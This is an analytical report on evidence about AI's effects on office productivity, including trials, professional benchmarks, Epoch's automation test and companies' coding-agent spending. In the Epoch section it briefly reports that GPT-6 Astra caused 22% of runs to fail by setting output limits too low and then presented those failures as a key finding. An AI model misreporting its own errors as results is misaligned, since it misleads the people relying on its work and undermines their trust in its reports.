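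Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and brief reports. A random half could use ChatGPT. They took 40% less time than the others, and graders who didn't know who had used it scored their work 18% higher.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher. The researchers also designed a business case that the model would probably get wrong, in which the spreadsheets pointed to one answer and the interview notes to another. About 84% of the consultants without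 AI solved it, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

The consultants who got the business case wrong had no obvious warning, because GPT-4 answered it as fluently as the other tasks. Newer models would probably solve that case, but employees still have to judge which tasks suit the current model.

### Lawyers and accountants

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), 127 law students did six legal tasks, some with AI and some without. The tools were o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal research tool that looks up sources. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. The students' analysis was deeper with o1-preview, but some of their work contained invented material. With Vincent AI, they made about as many such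 errors as without AI.

These gains are large, but they come from students working on set exercises. The trial did not include other parts of a practising lawyer's job, such as finding the relevant facts in a client's files, answering for mistakes and sometimes persuading an opponent.

The evidence on accountants comes from real work, but AI use was not randomly assigned. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and examined records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week, spent about 8.5% less of their time on routine data entry, and closed the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner.

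The first two figures are hard to reconcile if AI caused both. 8.5% of a 40-hour week is 3.4 hours, enough to serve perhaps 9% more clients. AI might also have sped up other tasks, but accountants with many clients, or with simple ones, may have adopted it sooner. The shorter monthly close is more useful evidence because it lets a business act on its accounts a week earlier, though well-organised firms may also have been the first to buy AI.

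### Microsoft's trial at 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the randomised office-assistant trials described here. Microsoft recruited 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024, and the study followed 7,137 of their workers. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which summarises emails and meetings and drafts text in Microsoft's office programs. Six months of software records showed how long people spent on email, in meetings and on documents.

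Workers who received Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the control group, or about 11% of the pre-trial average of 11.7 hours. The more widely quoted reduction of 3.6 hours, or 31%, applies to people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

To avoid a selection effect, the researchers used the random assignment to estimate the effect of regular use. The two published figures imply that receiving a licence raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. If only those extra regular users saved time, they must have saved an average of 1.3 ÷ 0.36 = 3.6 hours a week each to produce the overall average of 1.3. Occasional users probably saved some time too, so 3.6 is probably too high. A company that plans to buy licences for all its staff should use 1.3 hours a week, about 3% of a 40-hour week, as its starting estimate.

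Other results were mixed:

- Regular users grouped their email into blocks, which gave them about four more hours a week of uninterrupted time.
- They may have finished documents 5% to 25% faster, though the evidence for this is weaker.
- They didn't produce significantly more documents or spend significantly more time in Word.
- Time in meetings didn't change, even though meetings were where workers used Copilot most.

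Dillon and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether a change needs other people's agreement. An employee can answer email differently without asking anyone, but shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone in it to agree. The typical worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it. Workers with more such colleagues showed much the same pattern, so the researchers think larger changes need time and effort across the whole organisation.

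Use also varied widely from firm to firm. At one firm, workers with licences used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks on average, and at another in 75%. A worker's firm predicted their use much better than their industry did, and better than their own earlier habits. Training and management may explain the differences between firms, but Dillon and colleagues couldn't observe either.

The trial is strong evidence about email time but weak evidence about productivity, because its records contain no information about the content of anyone's work. Nobody knows whether the emails and documents were better or worse. An earlier report on the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat faster, so they probably weren't neglecting their email. The trial also tested a 2024 version of Copilot, and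 the assistants that companies buy now can do much more.

### Scientists' saved hours and growing backlogs

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

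Seven hours is more than a sixth of a 40-hour week, and far more than the 1.3 hours in Microsoft's trial. Better models may explain part of the difference. But the scientists estimated their own savings, and in METR's 2025 trial developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI, also took part in the survey. The backlog result is a little more believable because it is less flattering to the product.

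Suppose researchers in a laboratory think of 10 hypotheses a month and test 8, so their backlog grows by 2 a month. With AI they think of 14 and test 9, so it grows by 5. They have 40% more ideas but test only 12.5% more, because experiments still need equipment, samples and time. Software teams have the same problem when code arrives faster than anyone can review it.

A longer backlog could still be useful if the scientists can tell which of the 14 ideas are most promising. Their 9 tests may then lead to more discoveries than 9 tests of the first ideas they had. Without some way to rank the ideas, the extra 4 are worth very little. The survey didn't count discoveries, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

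Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with 10 of the company's researchers and engineers, also describes checking AI-generated ideas as the next bottleneck. It warns that peer review, in which scientists check each other's papers before publication, will need help.

Many scientists adopt AI without expecting it to improve their science. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. Employers and funders often reward the number of papers, so AI can help a researcher's career without improving science.

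In a widely quoted 2024 paper, Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that AI had helped a company's scientists discover 44% more new materials. The result is best ignored, because MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

### Epoch's test on its own work

All the studies so far measured people working with AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do some of its employees' tasks alone. In November 2026 it tried six models, including the two that led its index of benchmark scores. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

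An October round, with slightly older models, shows more clearly what they got wrong. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

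Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch graded the work with a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee, and that a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score, 65%. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes.

The time AI saves depends on which requirements its work misses, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI saves 65% of the time. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, and checking the AI's version takes one. If only formatting is missing, repairs might take two hours, saving the employee seven. If the AI left out the design of the experiment, repairs might take eight hours, saving only one.

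The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to copy when it designed a graphic, but it included too much information, while Epoch's own designer drew a simple chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

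Averages can also make a model seem closer to finishing a task than it is. If a report has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, with no link between its mistakes, it meets all 20 in only 36% of attempts.

Epoch's test is strict. It judges models on their first attempt, but a new employee's first attempt would often need corrections too, and a model would presumably do better with comments and a second try. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, its scores could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work. The test is small and covers one organisation, whose research staff are unusually demanding.

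Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's general index of AI ability, up from 166 for Fable 5.1 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It nevertheless did not meet the employee standard.

### Tests in which AI matched professionals

On another test, models do about as well as paid professionals. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, has tasks from 44 occupations, including law, accounting and nursing. Professionals in each occupation compare a model's work with that of an experienced colleague, without knowing which is which. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had matched or beaten the professional in 83% of comparisons. OpenAI's newer models are stronger, and its *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model of that name as state of the art in professional work.

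GDPval and Epoch's test can give different results without either being wrong. GDPval compares the AI's work with one professional's and counts a tie as a success, even if both versions need corrections. Epoch judges whether the work is good enough to use, a standard that human work can also fail, as some of the human patches did in METR's study of maintainers. GDPval also supplies clear instructions and the necessary files, while the models in Epoch's test had to work out much of what the organisation wanted.

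The choice of tasks matters at least as much. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose demanding and valuable fields, including finance, law and chip design, and the best model scored 12% when they released the benchmark in early November. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). A low score on such tasks is weak evidence about routine office work, just as a high score on GDPval is weak evidence about the hardest work.

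Even if a company's work exactly matched the tasks in GDPval, someone would still have to check the model's output. Out of 100 documents from a model with an 83% score, 17 would be worse than the professional's version. Some of those 17 might still be usable, but a reviewer would have to read all 100 to find the ones that aren't.

### Why mistakes are harder to find

Automatic tests catch many software faults before a person has to look, and crashes are hard to miss. METR (2025) suspected that models did better on benchmarks than in use partly because researchers pick benchmark tasks that a computer can grade, while much real work can't be graded that way.

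Mistakes in documents are often omissions. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. She can avoid tax on up to $250,000 of the gain only if she lived there for two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly said that both dates qualified, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so a long delay could cost her the tax break.

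A reviewer who checked every sentence of that answer would find nothing wrong. To notice the missing deadline, the reviewer has to know the rule and consider what might happen to the sale, which is a large part of the work the agent was supposed to save. Surge AI sells data for training models, so it benefits from showing that models have more to learn, but the example is sound.

Invented facts are easier to check for, provided someone has the sources. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes a test of 120 legal tasks across 24 practice areas, in which testers grade each document against a rubric and compare it with its source files. A law firm can also compare documents with their sources, but checking a citation properly means reading the case.

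Better models can make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Mollick (2026), who writes about AI and work, used Fable 5.2 before its release and thought it often worked at an expert's level. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he argues that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. A reviewer who has seen fifty good documents in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

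The consequences also take longer to appear. A broken website loses customers the same day, but a weak clause in a contract might do no harm until a dispute years later. Short trials therefore tend to miss this harm.

### Checking work that moves to someone else

When a writer skips the checking, the reader often has to do it. Suppose an employee has to write a report that a colleague will use:

| Hours | Without AI | With AI, and the writer checks | With AI, and the writer doesn't check |
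|---|---|---|---|
| Writer drafts | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Writer checks and corrects | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Colleague reads and repairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Writer's own hours | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If the company records only the writer's time, the writer who doesn't check looks nine times as fast as someone working without AI, but the company has saved nothing because the colleague now does the work. The careful writer saves the company two hours but looks much slower than the one who doesn't check.

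Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States for *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*. In the survey, 40% said that in the past month they had received workslop, their term for AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. Recipients reported spending nearly two hours on each instance, working out what it meant, correcting it or asking the sender about it.

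The survey is good evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence of its size. Recipients had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and people remember irritating documents better than ordinary ones. People also wrote bad documents before ChatGPT, so some of those two hours would have been lost without AI. BetterUp, which ran the survey with Stanford researchers, sells coaching to employers and benefits from concern about how people work.

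Work that AI users shift onto colleagues can also distort a randomised trial. In Microsoft's experiment, people with and without Copilot worked at the same firms and emailed each other. If Copilot's drafts were longer, people in the control group would have spent more time reading them, which would make Copilot's users look faster by comparison. The effect was probably small, because few people on most teams had Copilot, but it could be large in a company where half the staff have it. Randomising whole departments instead of individuals would reduce the problem but not remove it, because departments also email each other.

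People can also spend the time they save on other work. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* suggests that if AI makes meetings more useful, people may hold more of them. Those extra meetings could be worthwhile or a waste of time. Choi and Xie found that the accountants moved time from data entry to talking with clients and checking quality, which probably helps clients but wouldn't show up in a count of completed accounts.

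To tell these cases apart, a company can choose work with a clear end, such as a signed contract, a settled insurance claim or a closed month of accounts, and compare the total hours spent on it with those spent on similar work before AI. The total should include the hours of everyone who handled the work, including those who reviewed or repaired it. Tracking a small sample carefully from start to finish is more informative than surveying all staff about how many hours they saved. An expert should also review some of the finished work without knowing which pieces used AI, and repeat the review six months or a year later, when more mistakes have come to light.

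## Weighing the bill against the gain inside a company

Even if a company knows how much more finished work its staff produce with AI, after accounting for the hours they spend on checking and repairs, it still has to compare that gain with what the tools cost. Uber had to do this publicly in 2026, when its spending on coding agents grew much faster than its evidence of results.

### Uber's 2026 budget

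Uber encouraged its staff to use AI tools, above all Claude Code, as much as they could, and ranked engineers by usage on internal leaderboards (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, reports that the share of Uber's developers using Claude Code rose from 32% in December 2025 to 63% in February. Quartz repeats a Forbes report that the share rose from about a third in February to 84% in March. But The Pragmatic Engineer gives 84% as the share using any coding agent, so that jump probably mixes two measures.

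In April Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's chief technology officer, said that the budget he thought he would need was "blown away already" (Tech Newsday's *Uber’s AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* (2026)). Willison wasn't surprised, because Uber must have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could know how popular agents would become. The overrun shows that Uber forecast badly, but not that it wasted money.

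Uber's figures for AI-written code from that spring are easy to misread because they count different things. In April the company said that AI wrote nearly 70% of its code, and that its in-house agent wrote about 1,800 code changes a week on its own. A few weeks later the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the share was about 10%, but he was counting only code from autonomous agents. The 70% may also leave out code written with command-line tools such as Claude Code. The Pragmatic Engineer puts AI's share inside code editors at 65% to 72%, and counts everything written with command-line tools as AI's work.

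In May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast that it was hard to connect the company's use of Claude Code with anything customers had received. "That link is not there yet," he said (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). He thought Uber might be shipping more, but he couldn't conclude from the usage figures that it was producing, say, 25% more useful consumer features. He also said that Uber would have to start weighing tokens against headcount, and Quartz reports that the company was already slowing its hiring to offset its AI spending.

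Macdonald didn't say the gain was zero, and his example of 25% is a high standard. A gain of 5% could easily cover a typical engineer's bill without being noticeable in a list of new features.

Uber then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 of tokens a month on each coding agent, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). By August Naga was writing that the era of "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, was coming to an end. He credited better engineering and said that Uber hadn't restricted access. His statement about access seems to conflict with the cap, although few employees would reach $1,500 if typical bills were $150 to $250 a month, as Quartz reports.

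Uber's engineers did find real savings, which Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, describes:

- They send small tasks to cheaper models.
- They limit interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million.
- They keep stored context for an hour instead of five minutes. Engineers often pause for longer than five minutes, and the model then has to process the whole conversation again at a higher price.
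- They show each engineer the running cost of a session.

Uber reported at the end of August that weekly agent requests had grown 9.4-fold since February, while total spending had been roughly stable since April. Spending had risen between February and April. With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests had fallen 34% from its peak. If all the growth in requests had come after April, the bill would still have been about six times as high with that saving alone (9.4 × 0.66 = 6.2). Much of the growth must therefore have come before April, or from requests that Uber sends to cheaper models.

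These are good results for cost control, but users, requests and cost per session don't measure useful features, so they don't answer Macdonald's question. Neither does the share of pull requests attributed to agents, which *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) puts at more than 70%. One of Uber's engineering leaders had already described the company's measures as "activity metrics, not business outcomes" (ShiftMag's *How Uber Engineers Use AI Agents*).

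### Meta, Microsoft and the retreat from token rankings

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* quotes Fortune's report that a dashboard ranking Meta's employees by token use recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, Fortune calculated that the top user's 281 billion tokens would cost more than $1.4 million. The real cost was probably much lower, because agents mostly re-read stored context. If 98% of the tokens were re-reads at a tenth of the full price, the bill for the month would be nearer $170,000, which is still about a year's pay for an engineer.

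Microsoft told its Experiences + Devices division, which works on products such as Windows and Outlook, to stop using Claude Code by the end of June and switch to Microsoft's own Copilot CLI, according to Windows Central. Rajesh Jha, the executive in charge, explained in a memo that Microsoft could work directly with GitHub to fit Copilot CLI to its own code and security requirements. The Decoder, citing The Verge, reports that developers had come to prefer Claude Code to Microsoft's product, and that cancelling the licences would cut costs just as the financial year ended on 30 June.

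The cancellation is weak evidence that AI costs more than human employees, though Angelo (2026) treats it as a sign of this in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem*. Microsoft's engineers swapped one agent for another, and neither the stated reason nor the reported one involves a comparison with salaries.

Other companies were also giving up on rewarding AI use. Duolingo had tied performance reviews partly to it, but dropped the policy after staff objected that it rewarded using the tools over getting results. ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) quotes a Bain consultant who said clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. She pointed out that even at $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month that no manager had planned for.

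Not every company pulled back. For *token spend breaks budgets*, Gergely talked to people at 15 businesses in the spring. About half of the businesses had decided to let spending rise while they started to measure its effects. One healthcare company had a monthly spending leaderboard and wanted its developers to spend more.

### Why a target for AI use spoils the measure

When a company doesn't reward token use, heavy use suggests that engineers have work that suits AI, because they start an agent when they expect it to help. Ranking engineers by token use gives them another reason to start one, since they get the status or better review while the company pays the bill.

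Gergely describes developers who run agents only to move up internal leaderboards. An engineer at a fintech company said its latest performance review had rated developers on how well they used AI, which gave everyone another reason to use it as much as they could. Macdonald said of Uber that engineers who never see an invoice may treat the tools as free.

Suppose an engineer who costs $200,000 a year needs $400 of tokens a month for useful work, which raises their output by 6%, or $1,000 a month. To climb the company's ranking of AI usage, they also have agents re-read the code every night, which costs another $800 a month. The company now pays $1,200 a month for a gain worth $1,000. A manager who looks at usage sees that it has tripled and reports a success, while one who compares cost with output sees a loss and may cancel a tool that was returning 2.5 times its cost before the ranking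 began.

The company also can't later use data from those months to estimate how much it gains from spending on tokens. For example, if Uber's engineers padded their use in the spring, some of the later fall in cost per session may have come from engineers no longer padding, not from better engineering.

### The break-even gain

The break-even gain is the percentage increase in an engineer's useful output needed to cover the cost of the AI. It equals the yearly AI bill divided by the yearly cost of the engineer. For an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, a bill of $500 a month is $6,000 a year, so useful output has to rise by 3%. At $2,000 a month, it has to rise by 12%.

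The $500 to $2,000 range applies only to the heaviest users in Forbes's report on Uber, as given by Quartz. Most engineers there cost $150 to $250 a month. Anthropic reports similar costs for Claude Code in large organisations, with an average of about $13 per developer per active day and 90% of users below $30. Someone who spent $30 on each of 21 working days would reach $630 a month, so most developers need a gain of well under 4% to cover the bill.

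| AI bill per month | Who spends this much | Bill per year | Break-even gain for a $200,000 engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Average Claude Code user in a large organisation | $2,400 | 1.2% |
| $500 | Lower end of Uber's heaviest users | $6,000 | 3% |
| $2,000 | Upper end of Uber's heaviest users | $24,000 | 12% |
| $3,000 | Average developer at a small AI start-up | $36,000 | 18% |
| $10,500 | Someone who spends $500 every working day | $126,000 | 63% |

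The last two rows are based on Gergely's interviews. The start-up's average had been about $200 six months earlier. At the fintech company, some developers were spending $500 a day.

The same bill requires a larger productivity gain where pay is lower. Willison calculates that an Uber engineer who reached the cap on two tools would add $36,000 a year to the company's costs, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay of its American engineers. For an engineer who costs $60,000, a $24,000 bill requires a 40% gain. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run AI models, has said that something is wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 isn't using $250,000 of tokens. To cover that bill, the engineer's output would have to rise by 50%.

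The bill has to be weighed against the gain in useful output. Chen and Stratton's estimates from company records rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work, and spending $2,000 a month on every engineer would need a gain that large to break even. A typical bill of $200 needs a gain of only 1.2%, so ordinary use is easy to justify. But a gain that small is almost impossible to distinguish from zero in company-wide totals, so they can't readily show whether the spending is worthwhile.

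The calculation also assumes that 1% more output is worth 1% of the engineer's cost. Companies hire engineers because they expect their work to be worth more than their pay, so the break-even gain may be lower. It is higher if the company has already done its most valuable projects and the extra output goes into features few people want.

### Average cost and extra cost

Suppose an engineer merges 3 pull requests a week, or 13 a month, and starts using $1,000 of tokens a month. If merges rise by 24%, as they did among Microsoft's early users of command-line agents, the engineer now merges about 16.1 a month, at a token cost of about $62 each. But the engineer would have merged 13 of them anyway, so the $1,000 bought only 3.1 more, at about $320 each.

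AI adds $62 to the cost of a pull request, but the decision to buy depends on the $320 that each additional pull request costs. That still looks cheap next to the engineer's pay. At $200,000 a year, the engineer costs about $16,700 a month, or about $1,280 for each of the original 13 pull requests.

Tokens are only part of the cost of an additional pull request. The table adds colleagues' time and repairs at $100 an hour. The hours are invented, so a company should replace them with its own.

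| Costs included | Total per month | Per additional pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $1,000 | $320 |
| Also one hour to review each additional pull request | $1,312 | $420 |
| Also half an hour of extra review on all 16.1, because the code is longer | $2,118 | $680 |
| Also five hours repairing faults after release | $2,618 | $840 |

At $840 each, the additional pull requests are still cheaper than the original ones if they are equally useful. If only half of them lead to anything users want, each useful one costs about $1,680, and the company would have done better to hire. The result depends much more on review time and usefulness than on the price of tokens, since halving that price would save only $160 per additional pull request.

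An average can also hide waste in the last dollars spent. Suppose the first $200 of tokens raises merges by 20%, or 2.6 pull requests, and the next $800 adds only 4%, or about half a pull request. The token cost per extra pull request is $77 for the first $200 and about $1,540 for the next $800, which is more than the engineer's own work cost per pull request. The average is still the same $320 as before. A company choosing a spending limit therefore needs to know how many extra merges the last few hundred dollars produce.

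### Cost per merged pull request

Some companies are moving from counting tokens to measuring what the tokens produce. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026) describes one such measure, cost per merged pull request, which is the total cost of AI-assisted development divided by the number of changes that pass review and get merged, with rework and defects tracked alongside. MIT Technology Review published the underlying article, but HPE produced it. The article recommends that companies run their own models, and HPE sells computers for doing so.

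Cost per merged pull request is a better measure than cost per token, which can fall while agents loop uselessly, but it is easy to game. A team that costs $160,000 a month and merges 100 pull requests pays $1,600 for each. If it splits the same work into 200 pull requests, the figure drops to $800 even though nothing has improved. The team can also lower the figure by reviewing less carefully, giving agents lots of trivial maintenance, or leaving salaries out of the total.

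Cost per pull request can mislead even an honest team. If agents let engineers take on difficult changes they used to avoid, it may rise while the work becomes more valuable. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* notes that whether the extra pull requests justify their cost depends on their value.

A company can make the number harder to game by including all pay and review time, counting only changes that survive 30 days without a fix, and publishing the cost per finished feature beside it. Comparing models on a fixed set of tasks avoids much of the problem, because nobody can lower the cost by splitting the work. Uber built such a benchmark from 1,075 of its own merged pull requests and uses it to choose a model for each kind of task, according to QCon San Francisco's *Running Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026). The benchmark shows which model does a job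 most cheaply, but not whether the job was worth doing.

### Gartner's forecast

Gartner (2026), a firm that advises companies on technology, predicts that AI coding costs will pass the average developer's salary by 2028. It expects token use to keep rising as light users become regular ones, vendors to charge by usage instead of by seat, and AI companies to raise prices to pay for their infrastructure.

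Anthropic has already begun charging its larger business customers by usage. They used to pay up to $200 per user per month for a set amount of discounted usage, and now pay a flat fee plus a charge for what they use. An adviser on software licences said this could double or triple heavy users' costs (PYMNTS's *Rising AI Adoption Is Driving Up Enterprise Costs*).

The assumption about prices looks weaker. Ramp's customers paid 21% less per million tokens after one month, and companies have found cheaper models for much of their work. Some of these are open models, which anyone can download and run. Gergely reports in *tech companies move to open AI models* that a code review at Uber costs $0.30 with the most expensive open model it tested and $0.50 to $2.50 with leading commercial models. AT&T cut the cost of some advanced tasks, including coding, by as much as 56% with a 2% loss of quality.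 Gergely describes this as a 56% cut in AT&T's whole AI bill, but the quoted report covers only some tasks.

The forecast can still be right while prices fall, since use can grow faster than prices drop. Rogelberg cites a Bain report that the cost of a token halved in the year to December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. At half the price, 5.5 times as many tokens cost 2.75 times as much. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

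Gartner's forecast requires very fast growth, however. To match a $100,000 salary, the AI bill would have to reach about $8,300 a month, 42 times the current average of roughly $200 for Claude Code. An older version of Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* page gave an average of $50 to $60 a month in 2025, when Sonnet 4 was current, so the average has grown about 3.6-fold in roughly a year. At that pace, it would reach $8,300 in about three more years, in 2029.

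Even that pace may be hard to keep up. The average daily cost rose only from $6 to $13. The rest of the increase came from developers using Claude Code on more days, about 15 a month instead of 9, and a month has only about 21 working days. If everyone used it every working day and the daily cost kept growing as it has, the bill would take more than four years to pass the salary.

Agents that start without a person could exceed this limit, since they don't depend on an engineer's working day. Uber says that a growing share of its sessions begin this way. Some developers already spend more on AI than they earn. But the forecast is about average spending, and a company whose AI bill equals its payroll needs its engineers to produce twice as much to break even. Managers who don't see such a gain can cap spending, as Uber did and as Gartner recommends. Average costs will probably exceed salaries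 only where agents double output, or where managers don't check whether they do.

### The case against rationing

Critics of spending limits argue that a company that cuts use early never finds out what the tools could do. Most of the businesses in Gergely's interviews that let spending rise had considered cutting it, but decided not to because they didn't yet know the effect on productivity. Some had good reasons to let it rise. The healthcare company with the spending leaderboard, for example, said the same team was keeping everything running while traffic grew more than tenfold a year.

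Cohen (2026) argues in *Our AI agent experience*, an opinion piece written with Joe Mohen, that managers should compare the cost of a finished piece of work with and without AI. An agency quoted one of their companies $60,000 for a new website. Three employees who had never built a website made it in three days, using a few hundred dollars of tokens. At $800 a day for each person, the total is under $8,000.

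Comparing the cost of finished work is the right method, but two business owners chose this example and judged the result themselves. The agency's price may also have included upkeep and other services. One successful website doesn't show how much the company spent on AI projects that failed.

A low cap on AI spending can still cost a company more than it saves. Managers at one games studio thought $200 a month per developer was too much for Claude Code, although a developer who costs $100,000 a year would need to produce only 2.4% more to cover it. Accenture advised companies in July to avoid blanket cuts. In October it began to pay centrally for only $29 of Claude per person per month, and projects had to cover anything above that from their own budgets. Some of its staff had been using $500 to $1,000 a month. Accenture disputes that it has imposed a firm limit. Charging tokens to the project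 that uses them helps because the same manager sees both the bill and the result.

Equal caps restrict the heaviest users most. Accenture found that fewer than 10% of users and workflows account for most of the bill in nearly every case it examined. Some of those users are wasting money, and others are probably doing the most valuable work. A cap limits both groups, so a company should look at what its heaviest users finish before it limits them.

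A company can also test its spending cap by randomly giving half its teams a limit of $500 per developer per month and the other half $1,500, then comparing the features they finish and their repair hours over six months. Nobody has to give up AI, so enthusiasts like those who refused to join METR's trial would have less reason to object. The test needs many teams because most developers never reach $500, so any difference will come from a few heavy users.

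## Effects on profits, jobs and national productivity

Coding agents can pay for themselves without visibly changing a company's profit. For example, a company might have $100 million in yearly operating profit and 200 developers who each cost $200,000 a year. If agents make the developers 5% more productive, the extra output is worth about $2 million a year. At a typical $200 a month per developer, the agents cost almost $0.5 million, so the net gain is about 1.5% of profit. Losing one large customer could easily reduce profit by more than that.

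### What managers say about profits

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of those surveyed, 37% said AI had added to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, which is close to operating profit). That share was about the same as a year earlier, although the share whose organisations were scaling up AI across the business had risen from 38% to 44%. Only 6% credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and called its effect significant.

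The 37% figure is a share of respondents, weighted by the size of their country's economy, though people often repeat it as a share of companies. Many respondents were top executives, but some had no management role and may not know what affects their employer's profit. The sample is also small enough that, even with perfectly random sampling, the survey could have missed a rise of about three points in the true share.

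In the same survey, 80% of those who use AI at work said it had improved their own productivity. They picked this from a list of possible experiences, so saving ten minutes a week counted as much as saving ten hours. Even a large time saving raises profit only if the company sells more or spends less on labour. If its competitors save as much, they may all cut prices. Customers would then get the benefit and profits wouldn't change, though the economy would still be more productive.

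The answers of the 37% who reported an effect on profit are weak evidence too. To answer accurately, they would have to know what the profit would have been without AI, and McKinsey didn't ask them to show any accounts. McKinsey also sells advice on turning AI use into profit, so it benefits from a gap between personal gains and company profits.

Questions about one department should be easier to answer. Among respondents whose organisations use AI in software engineering, about a third said it had cut software engineering costs in the past year, and 31% said it had raised revenue. These answers relate more directly to coding tools, but they still depend on managers' guesses about what AI caused.

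### Surveys by economists and central banks

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

The executives surveyed in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so the three-year window began around the time ChatGPT appeared and ended just as many companies were starting to use coding agents. A firm that bought agents in October 2025 could truthfully report no effect over three years and still benefit a lot from them by the following summer.

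An answer of "no effect" may also mean an effect too small to notice. If AI raised a firm's output per hour by 1% over three years, no executive could separate that gain from the effects of changes in prices, products and staff. The survey is therefore good evidence against large gains before 2026, but it can't distinguish a small gain from none.

The executives predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, increasing output by 0.8% and cutting employment by 0.7%. These figures are consistent, since 0.8% more output from 0.7% fewer people is about 1.5% more output per person. But Yotzov and colleagues also report that these executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so many had little experience on which to base a forecast.

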